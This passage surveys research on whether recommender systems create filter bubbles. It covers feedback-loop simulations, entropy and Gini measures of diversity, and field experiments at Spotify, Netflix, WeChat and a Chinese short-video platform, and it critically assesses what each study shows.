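Whether the algorithm is to blame for the one-sidedness again depends on whether the feed is compared with a random sample of news or with what a person's friends post. A 2015 study by Facebook's researchers compared the political mix of news in a random sample, the links that people's friends posted, the links that the feed displayed, and the links that people clicked. As Pariser summarised it for Gizmodo, a random sample would have shown liberals 45 per cent conservative content. Their choice of friends reduced that share the most, and the algorithm then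 reduced what remained by about 8 per cent.

A personalised feed may show a reader viewpoints that her only alternative, the local newspaper, never printed. But the paper covered the council's budget whether or not she would have clicked on it, and her neighbours read the same report, so relying on the feed may leave her with less in common with them. The technology writer Simson Garfinkel, replying to Sunstein, warned that it is "all too easy to mourn" the days of three American television networks. Sunstein had acknowledged that the older media had biases and limitations. Critics can reasonably hold a feed to a higher standard than the old newspaper met, but they then have to defend that standard.

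### The critics' argument, step by step

The full argument has six premises:

1. Recommender systems infer people's interests from their past behaviour.
2. The systems show people more of the same than they would otherwise come across.
3. People mostly take what the systems show them.
4. What people watch, hear and read becomes narrower.
5. Their tastes or beliefs follow.
6. This harms them or their society.

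The first premise describes most of these systems fairly well. The word "otherwise" in the second raises the problem of the baseline. The third requires only that searching, friends and other services don't make up for what the recommendations leave out, so it can be true even if people don't accept every recommendation.

Consumption could still stay varied if people seek out the unusual items on a narrow page. Two documentaries among twenty titles are enough for somebody who watches one programme a night. Even if consumption narrows, tastes may not, since a person who has seen too many comedies may come to want something else. The last premise involves a value judgement, because somebody who falls in love with jazz and gives up all other music has narrower tastes but may be happier.

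The three meanings of "filter bubble" correspond to the second, fourth and fifth premises, so each needs its own evidence. Uncertainty also accumulates across the premises. If the first premise is certain and each of the other five has an 80 per cent chance of being true given those before it, the argument has only a 33 per cent chance of being sound.

However, some complaints about filter bubbles depend on only some of the steps. A person who never hears of a film they would have loved has lost something even if their tastes never change. So had Pariser's friend who missed the news of the oil spill. The claim that personalisation divides a society depends on nearly all the steps.

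### Objections to the concept

Dahlgren (2021), in *A critical review of filter bubbles and a comparison with selective exposure*, accuses Pariser of moving between a weaker claim and a stronger one. The weaker claim is that two people get different results from the same search, which is true but trivial. The stronger claim is that personalisation cuts people off from opposing views and polarises society, which is interesting but poorly supported. Defenders can retreat to the weaker claim when the stronger one is challenged and return to it later, a tactic philosophers call a motte-and-bailey argument. The criticism seems fair to much of the popular discussion. Separating the argument's premises largely answers it, because defenders then have to support each step.

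Dahlgren also points out that choices don't reliably reveal preferences. An atheist may visit a religious website to look for counterarguments. But an algorithm that treats the visit as a sign of interest can still fill the atheist's feed with sermons, distorting what they see without matching their taste. He also objects that collaborative filtering draws on the behaviour of many people, so nobody is alone in a bubble. This counts against Pariser's claim that each person is alone, though a group of similar people could still share a narrow selection.

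A more damaging psychological objection is that people have only a modest preference for information that supports their views, about 0.36 standard deviations on average, and a much weaker tendency to avoid information that challenges them. Dahlgren concludes that people's information is very unlikely to keep narrowing until they are totally isolated. A partial narrowing remains possible, but he asks why technology should get so much of the blame if it plays only a minor part, and what the problem for democracy is if only a few people are isolated. One possible answer, from Stray and colleagues, is that averages may hide large effects on a few people, or small effects that build up over years. A few people can matter a great deal when the subject is violent extremism. So far, this is mainly a reason to look for such effects, since it doesn't establish that they occur.

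Bruns would like the term "filter bubble" to fall out of use. He argues that it is so vague that researchers have had to invent their own definitions, and that it has contributed to a moral panic about technology. Journalists and politicians can blame algorithms for voters they have lost, instead of asking why those voters left. He adds that many people with extreme views follow the mainstream press closely, if only to monitor their opponents, so they know what the other side thinks.

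His criticism applies mainly to politics. Bruns defines a filter bubble as a group of people who choose to communicate with one another and exclude outsiders. That definition doesn't mention algorithms and can't describe someone watching films alone, so a streaming service could narrow its members' viewing even if no such groups existed. Dahlgren thinks the effect of personalisation on variety is well worth studying, but without using the phrase "filter bubble". *Filter bubbles*, an encyclopedia entry by Miotto, Wan and Votta (2025), still treats the idea as a theory and describes the evidence as more complicated than the theory suggests.

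Stray and colleagues propose studying the feedback loop instead. They would measure what people engage with, what the system shows them and what they think, and test how each affects the next. The algorithm directly controls only the link from engagement to what people see, while the other two links depend on human psychology and on everything else in people's lives. Researchers have found some evidence for each link, but the effects are often small, and studies use incompatible measures. A study of streaming could use one measure throughout, such as the entropy of the genres that a service displays, that people play, and that they say they want.

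## How learning from its own recommendations can narrow a system's choices

A recommender system can narrow what it shows even if nobody's tastes change. It may predict a viewer's tastes accurately and still fill the page with one kind of title, because it scores each title separately. It may also underestimate how much a viewer likes a kind of title, stop showing it, and so never collect the data that would correct the mistake. Only the second problem requires a feedback loop, but each can make the other worse.

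### Scoring titles one at a time

Suppose a viewer wants a comedy on 60 per cent of evenings and a documentary on the other 40 per cent, and the system can't tell which kind of evening it is. Each title of the kind she wants that evening has a one in two chance of appealing to her. An accurate system therefore gives every comedy a score of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and every documentary a score of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the page shows the ten highest-scoring titles, all ten are comedies, and on 40 per cent of evenings she wants none of them.

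| Page | Average number of titles that appeal | Chance that at least one appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Ten comedies | 3.0 | 60% |
| Nine comedies, one documentary | 2.9 | 80% |
| Six comedies, four documentaries | 2.6 | 97% |

On average, the page of ten comedies has the most titles that appeal to her, so it gets the highest total when each title is scored separately. But she will watch only one or two things in an evening. The tenth comedy raises her chance of finding something to watch by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because the other nine are already enough on evenings when she wants a comedy. Replacing it with a documentary raises that chance by 20 percentage points.

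More accurate scores wouldn't help unless they could predict which kind of evening it was. De Pasquale and colleagues argue more generally that even perfect predictions can lead to very unequal exposure, because ranking concentrates attention at the top, so a small difference in score can become a large difference in visibility. Here, a person whose taste is split 60/40 between two kinds of title gets a page containing only the preferred kind, and the same would happen with a 51/49 split. The remedy is to choose the page as a whole, as calibration does by matching the mix of titles to the person's interests.

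### Lock-in after one ignored title

Now suppose the system knows nothing about the viewer, who would in fact play half the comedies and half the documentaries it showed her. A simple way to estimate the appeal of each genre is

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1 + \text{plays}}{2 + \text{showings}}$$

Both estimates start at 1/2. The system shows one documentary, and she ignores it, perhaps because the phone rang. The estimate for documentaries falls to 1/3, and the one for comedies stays at 1/2. If the system always shows the genre with the higher estimate, it will show only comedies until their estimate drops below 1/3. That may never happen, because the more comedies it shows, the closer their estimate gets to the true figure of 1/2. The chance that she never sees another documentary is about 62 per cent.

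If the system overestimates the appeal of comedies, it keeps showing them, and users' responses bring the estimate down. An estimate that is too low stays too low, because the system stops showing comedies and collects no more data on them.

Exploration, which means showing items whose appeal is uncertain, keeps the system from getting stuck on one genre. One method, Thompson sampling, draws a random value for each genre from the range the data make plausible and shows the genre with the higher draw. After a viewer ignored one documentary, another would have a one in three chance of coming next. Even if the system had since shown her a hundred comedies and she had played half of them, the chance would be about one in four.

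If a viewer chooses comedies 60% of the time and documentaries 40%, a system may reasonably recommend a page of ten comedies. The viewer then has no documentary to choose from that page, so the log contains no documentary plays. A system that treats this as a lack of interest will score documentaries even lower. With collaborative filtering, one such evening matters much less because the system also uses data from similar viewers, unless it has hardly shown them documentaries either.

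### Early simulations

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated such loops in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* to see whether they matter when many people use a system. The simulated users had fixed tastes, so any change in their behaviour had to come from something other than a change in taste. Each community had 100 users, and ten new items arrived in every round. Each user then picked one item they hadn't already chosen, based on how much they expected to like it and how high the system had ranked it.

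The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with random recommendations and with an ideal system that knew everyone's true tastes. They measured overlap by pairing each user with the most similar other user, then dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number chosen by at least one of them. If two people have each chosen ten items and share five of them, the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33.

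When the recommenders trained only once, after 50 rounds, the overlap between similar users' choices rose slightly and then returned to its level under the ideal system. When they retrained after every round, the overlap kept growing past that level, without making users any better off. Only random recommendations avoided this growth. Users whose choices moved closest to their neighbours' also tended to benefit least from what they chose, possibly because the models represented unusual tastes poorly.

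In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, retraining without allowing for the loop made users' choices more alike, which is a loss of aggregate diversity. They conclude that it also leads people to consume a narrower range of items, but every simulated user picked exactly one new item per round, so nobody could end up consuming fewer different items than before. In a preliminary test, weighting the data to correct for what the system had shown, much like the inverse propensity weighting described earlier, reduced the overlap and left users better off, which suggests that the biased log was at least partly responsible.

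Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, dropped the assumption of fixed tastes. They asked what happens if seeing an item changes how much a person likes it. Whether it does so in real life is a separate question, but the answer in theory depends on the direction of the change. In the simplest version, interest in an item after each showing is

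$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\,\mu_t + b$$

where $\mu_t$ is the interest after *t* showings and *k* and *b* are constants. Set *b* at zero and let interest start at 1. If *k* is 0.1, so that interest feeds on itself, it reaches 2.6 after ten showings and grows without limit. If *k* is −0.1, because familiarity wears the interest out, it falls to 0.35 and settles towards zero. The researchers also proved a version with chance variation. If an item keeps appearing, interest in it will eventually pass any limit, as long as high interest always has some chance of rising further and low interest some chance of falling further.

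In one simulation, a recommendation system showed a single user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Each click changed the user's interest in an item by a small amount, and each failure to click changed it equally in the opposite direction. Under every system except random selection, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most.

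Two of those systems explored, one of them using Thompson sampling. Exploration slowed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. A system with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests narrowed faster. Adding a little random error made that system narrow faster still, because it came across items that were more reinforcing than those it had originally ranked highest. Larger errors slowed the narrowing again. So exploration can lead a system to recommend a documentary it had wrongly ruled out, but it can also help the system find the items that most strongly reinforce a person's interests.

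The size of the catalogue also mattered. If the catalogue is fixed and the user never leaves, some items have to appear repeatedly. When the researchers added five new items at every step, as many as the user saw, interests stopped running to extremes under random selection and under both of the exploring systems. Interests still ran to extremes under the systems with perfect knowledge, which did not need to try new items.

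*Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) points out that this model treats users and items as independent of one another, whereas collaborative filtering works by connecting them. The model therefore can't show whether other people's choices would bring neglected items back or push everybody towards the same few.

### Two simulated years of shopping and listening

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, started from the real purchase histories of Americans who had shared their Amazon records and the real listening histories of people on the music site Last.fm. After removing people with too little activity, they had 1,021 shoppers with 1,448 items, and 366 listeners with 9,254 artists. The Amazon items seem to be types of product, such as coffee, rather than individual products.

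The researchers tested eight recommenders, including a neighbourhood method and Bayesian personalised ranking. They used the first six months of real data to train and check each one, then simulated the next 24 months day by day. Each simulated person made as many choices per day as the real person had. At the end of every month, they retrained each recommender on the simulated choices.

In the simulation, the adoption rate was the share of choices a person made from a list of 20 recommendations rather than alone. The researchers tested rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. When people chose alone, they picked from a pool in which 40 per cent of the items were generally popular, 40 per cent came from their own past and 20 per cent were new to them.

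To measure individual diversity, the researchers calculated a Gini coefficient for each person, which is higher when a few items account for more of that person's purchases or plays. The average coefficient rose steadily over the two years in both datasets, so individual diversity fell by this measure. The decline followed a similar path at every adoption rate. By the end, however, listeners with higher adoption rates had clearly more diverse histories than those with lower rates under all eight recommenders. On Amazon the differences were small, and with some recommenders diversity was slightly lower at middling rates than at the lowest or highest rates.

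Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the extra diversity at high adoption rates is illusory, because the feedback loop reduces diversity in the long run. But diversity also declined at an adoption rate of zero, where nobody takes a recommendation, so the recommender can't have caused that decline. Some of it probably comes from the rule for choosing without a recommendation, which draws four-fifths of its pool from hits and old favourites and updates both every month. Since the decline was similar at all rates, much of it at the higher rates may have nothing to do with recommendations either.

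Comparing adoption rates at the same date isolates the recommender's effect better, because it shows what the same people would have done otherwise. In that comparison, recommendations made listening more varied. The finding depends on how realistically the simulation models people choosing without recommendations. If real people are more adventurous on their own than the simulated ones, a recommender would add less variety and might even narrow their choices.

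The measure may also account for part of the decline. It compares only the items a person has already chosen, and the counts seem to cover the person's whole history. For example, a listener who plays ten songs every week, five by a favourite artist and one each by five artists she has never heard before, has a Gini coefficient of 0.33 after one week and 0.48 after ten. By this measure her listening has become less diverse, although her habits haven't changed and she has now heard 51 artists instead of six.

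The results for all users together are less favourable to recommenders, at least for shopping. With SpectralCF, one of the eight recommenders, the Gini coefficient for the whole Amazon catalogue was 0.71 if nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 if everybody always did. In one example, raising the adoption rate from 0.2 to 0.8 increased coffee purchases by 36 per cent and reduced purchases of electrical outlets by 86 per cent. With three of the recommenders, the average overlap between shoppers' histories more than doubled from the lowest adoption rate to the highest.

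On Last.fm the overlap never rose by more than about 15 per cent. The neighbourhood method reduced it slightly and brought little-known artists new listeners. SpectralCF made individual listening more even on Last.fm too, but mostly by spreading plays among artists people already listened to. A higher score for individual diversity therefore doesn't always mean people are discovering more.

### Narrowing inside item codes

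Generative recommenders, which produce an item's codes one after another, could narrow their recommendations in a way that older systems can't. If a model comes to use only a few values for the first code, it excludes whole regions of the catalogue at once. Yang and colleagues looked for this effect in a simulation with two sets of Amazon reviews, one for office products (about 4,900 users) and one for toys and games (about 19,400).

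A language model simulated each user. It received a record of recent choices and a profile based on the person's real purchases, then picked one of five recommended items. The recommender then retrained on all users' choices, and the cycle repeated 15 times. Every five cycles, the language model rewrote the profile to reflect the user's choices, while keeping the original as an anchor.

The researchers compared two conventional sequence models, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, with two generative ones, TIGER and a small version of OneRec without reinforcement learning. The table gives the average overlap between two users' recommendations at the end, and the Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly the recommendations were spread across the toys.

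| Model | Overlap, office products | Overlap, toys | Gini coefficient, toys, first to last cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.60 to 0.91 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.57 to 0.76 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| OneRec (generative) | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.90 to 0.92 |

On office products, the generative models kept users' recommendations more distinct. On toys, TIGER had the least overlap at the end, but OneRec had the most. Both generative models also concentrated their recommendations on a few toys from the beginning, so they had less room to narrow further. Even after 15 cycles, Mamba4Rec spread its recommendations across the toys more evenly than either of them.

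The researchers measured the entropy of the codes that the generative models used in each user's recommendations. In TIGER's recommendations for office products, entropy fell by 54 per cent for the first code, 40 per cent for the second and 13 per cent for the third. Across all users, the ten most common of the 256 possible first codes accounted for 27 per cent of recommendations in the first cycle and 87 per cent in the last. In a video app, this would be like limiting most people to a few broad subjects while still offering them many different videos within each. The entropy of OneRec's codes fell by only 13 to 19 per cent.

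The way engineers make the codes affected how much the choices narrowed. For office products, TIGER ended up using fewer distinct combinations with codes based on purchasing patterns than with codes based on product descriptions. The likely reason is that popular items that people buy together get similar codes, which helps the loop narrow choices from the start. For OneRec on toys, the description-based codes narrowed more at the finer levels, so neither kind always narrows less.

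Larger models kept more of the catalogue in use. After 15 cycles on the toys dataset, a version of OneRec with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training) still used 233 of the 256 possible third codes, while one with 0.5 billion used 70. Size made less difference on the office products dataset. The researchers ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the smaller gaps between models may be due to chance.

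### What simulated users can and cannot show

A simulation can include conditions that no company would try on its customers, such as giving identical people two different recommenders, holding their tastes fixed, or running for years without anyone leaving. This makes it a good test of whether a mechanism is possible. Chaney's experiment, for example, showed that retraining alone can make people behave more alike, even if their tastes never change.

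These simulations are much weaker evidence of how strong the effect is on a real service, because their results depend on rules the researchers wrote. Jiang's user becomes more and more attached to certain items because the model makes attachment reinforce itself. Barlacchi's shoppers return to old favourites because these make up 40 per cent of their pool. Yang's users have to accept one of the five items on offer in every cycle. They can't search for something else, ask a friend or close the app, as real people might to escape a narrow selection.

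Using a language model to play the user makes individual choices look more natural, but real users may still choose differently. Yang and colleagues did not check their simulated users' behaviour against real choices on the same products, and they warn against treating the size of the effects as an estimate for real services. A language model may also, for example, always prefer the item that best fits its written profile, which would make simulated users more predictable than real ones. A better test would simulate an A/B test that a company has already run and check whether the simulated users respond as the real ones did.

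### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

An experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms offers evidence of the feedback loop among real users. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform ran a campaign against late-night use, with short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers it was late and time to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 users in the campaign with 100,000 in a randomly assigned control group.

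Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a small bonus to the reminders' ranking scores for users in the campaign. It removed the bonus for each user once a reminder had appeared, so the campaign added at most one video to a feed of about 400 a day. About 18 per cent of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the control group.

Use between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75 per cent in the campaign group relative to the control group, and total use rose by 2.18 per cent. Late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher eight weeks after the campaign ended, and total use stayed about 1 per cent higher for six weeks before the difference faded.

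The researchers explain this as an escape from lock-in. The system had been showing some people too little celebrity content to discover that they liked it. When the reminders appeared, people responded, and the system learned from their response. In the researchers' model, the system starts with an estimate $m_0$ of how much of a certain kind of content a person wants. The true figure is θ, and new data move the estimate to

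$$m = (1-\omega)\,m_0 + \omega\,\theta$$

where ω is larger when the data are more informative. Updating is costly, so the system changes its recommendations only if the estimate moves far enough. Suppose the estimate is 0.2, the true figure is 0.6 and the system ignores any movement of 0.1 or less. Ordinary use says little about content that the system rarely shows, so ω might be 0.1. The estimate then moves only to 0.24, and nothing changes. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate moves to 0.4 and the system starts recommending more of that content.

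Several results fit this explanation. After the campaign, the kinds of video that had tended to appear alongside celebrity content gained the most space in users' feeds. Over the next eight weeks, the share of games videos in the feed was 3.9 per cent higher than in the control group (roughly 4.1 per cent instead of 3.9), while videos about books lost 2.4 per cent of their share. Live streams were outside the system that the campaign had altered, and people watched no more of them than before. If the celebrities had simply made people fonder of the app, live viewing would probably have risen too.

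Other results fit this explanation less well. The share of celebrity videos rose only 0.6 per cent after the campaign, much less than that of games, although the system had supposedly undersupplied celebrity videos. The researchers expected the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates point that way, but the differences between groups are too small to rule out chance.

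The experiment also had no group that received the reminders from a system that had stopped learning, so it can't separate the effect of the system's learning from the effect of a change in people's habits. People who stayed up later during the campaign may have kept doing so. If people watch more games and anime at 3 a.m. than at noon, more late-night use would shift their average feed even if the system had learned nothing new about their tastes. The effect is also surprisingly large for a single clip. If the reminders account for the whole difference between the groups, late-night use nearly doubled among people who saw one because of the campaign.

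The most plausible explanation for the full set of results is still that the system learned from people's reactions. This especially fits how changes in the feed followed earlier links with celebrity content. If so, a platform can't judge a campaign by people's immediate reactions alone, because those reactions also train the system. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could deliberately use such campaigns to discover interests their systems have missed, though they acknowledge that this could increase use further. Their comparison may understate the effect because both groups shared one recommender, so what it learned from the campaign group could also have changed the control group's feeds.

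## Whether streaming recommendations narrow what people watch and hear

Simulations show how a recommender could narrow people's choices, but only data from real services can show whether one does. The answer may be different for each person's choices than for everyone's combined. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, tried to reconcile two opposing beliefs about recommendations in online shops. Many customers said recommendations had helped them discover new products, while some researchers suspected that recommenders mostly helped products that were already popular. Both can be true if a recommender leads each person to new products but similar people to the same ones.

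### How individual and aggregate variety fit together

With entropy, the relation between the two levels is exact. If $p_{ig}$ is the share of person *i*'s viewing that belongs to genre *g*, and $\bar p_g$ is the average of that share across *n* people, then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(p_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_g p_{ig}\log_2\frac{p_{ig}}{\bar p_g}$$

Aggregate diversity equals average individual diversity plus a term for how much people's mixes of genres differ. That term is zero when everyone has the same mix.

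| Four viewers | Individual diversity | Difference between people | Aggregate diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each watches a different genre | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| All split their time between the same two genres | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| All split their time among all four genres | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The first two rows show the earlier example, in which people converge on the same two genres. If a recommender instead gets four specialists to watch everything, each person's viewing becomes more varied and more like the others', but aggregate diversity stays the same.

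Fleder and Hosanagar used a simple model to show how a recommender can concentrate sales. Customers with similar tastes buy one of two albums, A or B, one customer after another. Left alone, each would choose A with probability *p*. The shop recommends whichever album has sold more so far, and each customer follows the recommendation with probability *r*. The probability that the next customer buys A is therefore

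$$P(A) = \begin{cases} p(1-r)+r & \text{if A is ahead} \\ p(1-r) & \text{if A is behind}\end{cases}$$

Suppose 70 per cent of customers would choose A on their own and half follow the recommendation. Once A is firmly ahead, its share settles at 85 per cent. If B gets ahead through early luck, A's share settles at 35 per cent. In the long run A wins about 73 per cent of the time and B about 27 per cent. The winner's average share is 80 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for A without recommendations.

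In a fuller simulation, Fleder and Hosanagar modelled 50 customers with different tastes, who at first knew about only some of the 50 products. Each recommendation permanently added a product to those a customer knew about. Sales could still become more concentrated, because collaborative filtering can't recommend a product that hardly anyone has bought yet. Giving less weight to popular products when choosing recommendations did not necessarily prevent this. But Fleder and Hosanagar pointed out that a recommender could make sales more diverse if it replaced a best-seller list, which favours hits even more.

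### Ten podcasts on Spotify

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes a Spotify experiment on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. From 18 April to 2 May 2019, the second row of the app's home page showed them ten podcasts. For 405,401 users, a neural network picked the ten using their music listening and demographic details. The other 447,536 saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their own gender, age group and country.

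| Measure | Popular podcasts | Personalised podcasts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who played a podcast | 4.8% | 6.5% | +36.3% |
| Podcast streams per user | 0.077 | 0.099 | +28.9% |
| Entropy of categories, listeners only | 0.89 bits | 0.79 bits | −11.5% |
| Difference between listeners | 0.710 | 0.753 | +6.0% |
| Gini coefficient, 1,000 most-played podcasts | 0.692 | 0.642 | −7.2% |

The index of difference compares each listener's mix of categories with the average mix. With personalised recommendations, each listener's podcasts covered a narrower range of categories, listeners had less in common, and plays were less concentrated on the top podcasts. This pattern is the opposite of Fleder and Hosanagar's concern and closer to Pariser's.

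The 28.9 per cent increase came entirely from people who would not otherwise have played a podcast. Those who would have listened in either group played slightly fewer podcasts with personalised recommendations, and Holtz and colleagues estimate that these listeners' entropy was 11.3 per cent lower. When the researchers included everyone, counting people who played nothing as having zero entropy, personalisation raised average entropy by 21 per cent, mainly because more people listened to podcasts at all.

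The fall in individual diversity is less informative than it looks. Podcast listeners played only about 1.6 podcasts each in one group and 1.5 in the other, too few to show the range of anyone's listening. Much of the entropy must come from the podcasts' category tags. There were 13 categories, and the researchers divided each stream equally among those the podcast's makers had chosen. One episode of *World's Best Parents*, which has four tags, therefore scores 2 bits, while two episodes of different podcasts tagged only "True Crime" score zero. Holtz and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall occurred because the personalised recommendations were for podcasts with fewer tags.

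The measure also ignores music. Someone who has listened only to songs for years and then adds a history podcast has broadened their listening, even if their podcast entropy is zero.

The recommendations also led users to play 10 per cent more podcasts from elsewhere in the app, such as search and their own libraries, and lowered the entropy of that listening by 3 per cent. This could mean that their tastes had started to change. But the row disappeared as soon as somebody played or followed a podcast, so many of these plays may have come from people looking for another episode of something they had found there.

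The researchers followed both groups until 17 July. After the two-week experiment, the differences in their podcast habits shrank quickly and some disappeared, leaving little or no lasting effect. Spotify had removed the row, then in late May brought back the personalised version for everyone in a less prominent position, so both groups again saw the same kind of page.

### Listening that users choose and listening that Spotify chooses

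Music listening provides much longer histories. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, examined about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million users in July 2019. They gave every song an embedding based on which songs people put together in playlists. A person's score is the average similarity between the songs they played and the centre of their listening:

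$$GS(u) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \cos(s_j, \mu_u)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $s_j$ is the vector of song *j*, $w_j$ is the number of times the person played it, and $\mu_u$ is the average of the person's song vectors, weighted by plays. Near-identical songs give a score close to 1, while two equally played songs give 0.71 if their vectors have the same length and are at right angles. Unlike entropy, this measure can distinguish a person who plays two Beatles songs from one who plays a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

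The researchers measured variety separately for music that people found through search, their own collections or other users' playlists, and for "programmed" music from personalised playlists, radio stations, charts and editors' playlists. The programmed music was less varied for the vast majority of people. Those whose listening became more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 also tended to shift towards music they chose themselves.

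This doesn't show that the recommendations narrowed anyone's listening. Someone might choose everything from metal to folk but use a radio station for quiet piano music while working. Their programmed listening would be narrow because they wanted it to be, and without the station they might have played one piano album on repeat. Someone who develops an interest in a new kind of music may also search for it before the system recommends it, so the new interest could cause the shift away from recommendations. Anderson and colleagues say that they have not established cause. Programmed listening also covers more than personalised recommendations, since it includes playlists that human editors compile for everyone.

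They also found that people with varied listening were more likely to stay with Spotify. Among the least active subscribers, the narrowest listeners were the most likely to leave. The share of them who had left a year later was 30 percentage points above the service's average, compared with 5 points above it for the broadest listeners. Among the most active users of the free version, the share who became paying subscribers was 35 percentage points higher for the broadest listeners than for the narrowest. Keen music fans may be more likely both to listen widely and to pay, which could explain these differences. If variety itself kept people subscribed, Spotify would have a commercial reason to encourage it.

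The variety of a person's listening, compared with that of equally active users, stayed fairly stable. People's scores on this measure had a correlation of 0.72 with their scores a month later and 0.56 with their scores a year later. This suggests that variety is partly a lasting trait of the listener. Listening could still have narrowed overall, because these relative scores would stay the same if everyone narrowed together.

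Averages may also hide opposite patterns. *Follow the guides* (2021) analysed a year of complete listening histories from about 9,000 users of a music service and found that the relationship between using recommendations and listening widely depended on the type of user. Studies may therefore need to analyse listeners who rely on recommendations for everything separately from those who use them occasionally to find new artists.

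### An older and a newer Netflix

The Netflix experiment described earlier compared a frozen personalised system with one that Netflix kept improving. It involved 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days between February and April 2025. Aridor and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, this time using the shares of individual titles rather than genres.

| Measure | Improved system compared with frozen system |
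|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays | −1.2% |
| Different titles played per person | +1.2% |
| Total plays | +0.62% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |

The improved system moved recommendations and plays away from the most popular 5 per cent of titles and towards the next 45 per cent. Recommendations and plays for the least popular half changed little. Netflix had not designed any of the improvements to favour less popular titles, so the shift seems to have come from better predictions.

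Aridor and colleagues explain it with a model in which the recommender shows a hit whenever it can't identify a better match. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 60 would most enjoy a hit, 30 a moderately popular title and 10 a niche one. The system identifies the best match for half of the 30 and one of the 10, so it recommends the moderately popular title to 15 people, the niche title to one and the hit to the other 84. If it improved enough to identify the best match for 60 per cent of the 30 and 12 per cent of the 10, those numbers would average 18, 1.2 and 80.8. The moderately popular title gains most because it has a sizeable audience and enough viewing data for better software to use. The niche title gains little because it lacks data and few people would like it best.

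The experiment provides much less evidence about the range of any one person's tastes. The average member played 1.2 per cent more titles, but the extra ones could all have been crime dramas. Aridor and colleagues did not report how many genres each person watched, or how evenly. Both groups also had sophisticated personalised recommendations, so the comparison can't show whether people would watch more widely without any. All six researchers worked at Netflix during the project. That gave them access to an experiment no outsider could have run, but the company has an interest in showing that its recommender spreads viewing across more titles.

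The concentration of plays fell only about a fifth as much as the concentration of recommendations, probably because people also search for titles and continue series they have started.

Zielnicki and colleagues used their statistical model of Netflix viewing to estimate how viewing would change without the current recommendation system. Their results are easier to interpret using the inverse of the Herfindahl index, which is the number of equally watched titles that would produce the same concentration.

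| If Netflix instead recommended | Herfindahl index of viewing | Equivalent number of titles |
|---|---|---|
| Titles at random | −2.5% | +3% |
| The most popular titles, to everyone | +42.5% | −30% |
| Titles chosen by matrix factorisation | +37.5% | −27% |

By this estimate, Netflix's current system spreads viewing almost as widely as random recommendations would, and much more widely than a list of hits would. Matrix factorisation, though personalised, would concentrate viewing nearly as much as the list of hits. That fits Fleder and Hosanagar's warning about older collaborative filtering. But the researchers used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation, so the comparison may overstate Netflix's progress.

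The Gini coefficient would change by only about 1 per cent in any of these cases. It stays high because most of the roughly 7,000 titles probably attract few viewers under any system. The Herfindahl index gives most weight to the hits. A company could therefore report a large change in diversity or hardly any, depending on which index it chose.

The model also helps separate the effect of a recommendation from the taste that prompted it. Displaying a title to an average member roughly triples the chance that they play it. But members who receive a recommendation are already more likely to want the title, and they respond to the recommendation more strongly. Zielnicki and colleagues compared these members with average members who did not see the title recommended. They attribute 51 per cent of the difference in viewing to existing interest, 42 per cent to the stronger response of the members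 Netflix targeted, and 7 per cent to the basic effect of being shown the title. Therefore, even if people mostly watch what the service recommends, the service did not necessarily create the demand.

### Algorithms compared with friends

People who don't get their suggestions from an algorithm may get them from friends. Huang, Ji and Lin (2025), in *Algorithms vs. Peers*, compared the two sources in a section of the Chinese app WeChat that recommends articles. They randomly assigned 2,141,267 users to one of three feeds for two weeks. One feed contained articles chosen by an algorithm. The other two contained articles shared by friends, one with the friends' endorsements displayed and one without.

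WeChat labels each article with one of 60 subjects. The researchers counted an article as novel if the person had not clicked any article on its subject in the previous month. The share of novel articles was about 1.3 per cent higher in friends' feeds than in the algorithm's. But among the articles people clicked, the share was 2.8 per cent higher with the algorithm than with friends' articles that had no endorsements. Adding endorsements to friends' articles raised the share by only 0.7 per cent.

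In every group, people preferred familiar subjects. The odds of clicking an unfamiliar article were about half those of clicking a familiar one. If a familiar article had a 10 per cent chance of a click, a comparable unfamiliar one would have had about 5.4 per cent. The algorithm seems to have been better than friends at finding unfamiliar articles that a person would like, whereas friends shared more articles that were unfamiliar but didn't interest the person.

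The algorithm slightly narrowed the range of articles people were shown but slightly widened the range they clicked on. Data from the feed alone would have suggested that algorithms create filter bubbles, while clicks alone would have suggested the opposite. The true gap between friends and the algorithm as sources may be larger than these figures suggest, because WeChat filled the feed of friends' articles with algorithmic choices once those articles ran out.

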